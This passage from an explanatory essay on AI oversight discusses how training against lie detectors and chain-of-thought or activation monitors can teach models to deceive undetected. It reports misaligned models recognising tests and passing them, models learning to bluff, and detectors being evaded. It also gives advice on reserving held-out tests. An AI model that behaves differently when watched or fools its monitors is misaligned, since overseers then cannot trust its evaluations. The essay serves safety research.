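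This kind of learning can weaken a test that the developer never used in training. In MacDermott's example, suppose that half of the misaligned models recognise that they are being tested and behave well enough to pass 90% of the time. Misaligned models overall then pass 50% of the time instead of 10%. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 45 misaligned ones pass, so the chance that a selected model is aligned falls from 50% to 17%.

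### Dividing tests between training and selection

Verdicts on single responses speed up learning of whatever the verifier measures, including its mistakes. A lie detector can therefore be accurate enough to compare whole models but too weak to train on, provided that the models being compared lie in ways it has learnt to recognise. In the experiments by Cundy and Gleave, one detector setting caught about 68% of lies and flagged about 0.1% of truthful responses. Out of 1,000 responses, it would flag about 69 from a finished model that lies 10% of the time and about one from a fully honest model. That difference is large enough to separate the two models clearly despite the missed lies. But when the same setting was used in training with a weak penalty for drift, it produced models that lied undetected in about 90% of their responses.

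*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using a varied set of tests, training on some and keeping others to check the finished model. Cundy and Gleave advise developers to train only with detectors that catch more than 90% of lies on relevant data, keep the model close to an honest starting point, and monitor it with a method that wasn't used in the labelling.

The reserved tests should measure something that training has put less pressure on. Bronson Schoen, whom the essay quotes, notes that a developer who trains only on behaviour can still inspect the model's reasoning, and after that its internal activations, while a developer who trains on the activations has nothing further to inspect. In one encouraging result, from the simpler logic puzzles studied by Bottman and Oblomkov, a classifier fitted to the model's activations before training could still recover the true answer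 after the model had learnt to bluff, though that training put no pressure on the activations. Nanda expects that a developer who trains against one fixed classifier could probably fit a new one afterwards, but that refitting the classifier every hundred steps during training would tend to remove whatever such classifiers can detect.

Reserved tests protect against the mistakes of the tests used in training only if they don't make the same mistakes. Developers can measure how much the mistakes overlap by training a model against one test and then checking how much worse the others become at finding the misbehaviour that remains.
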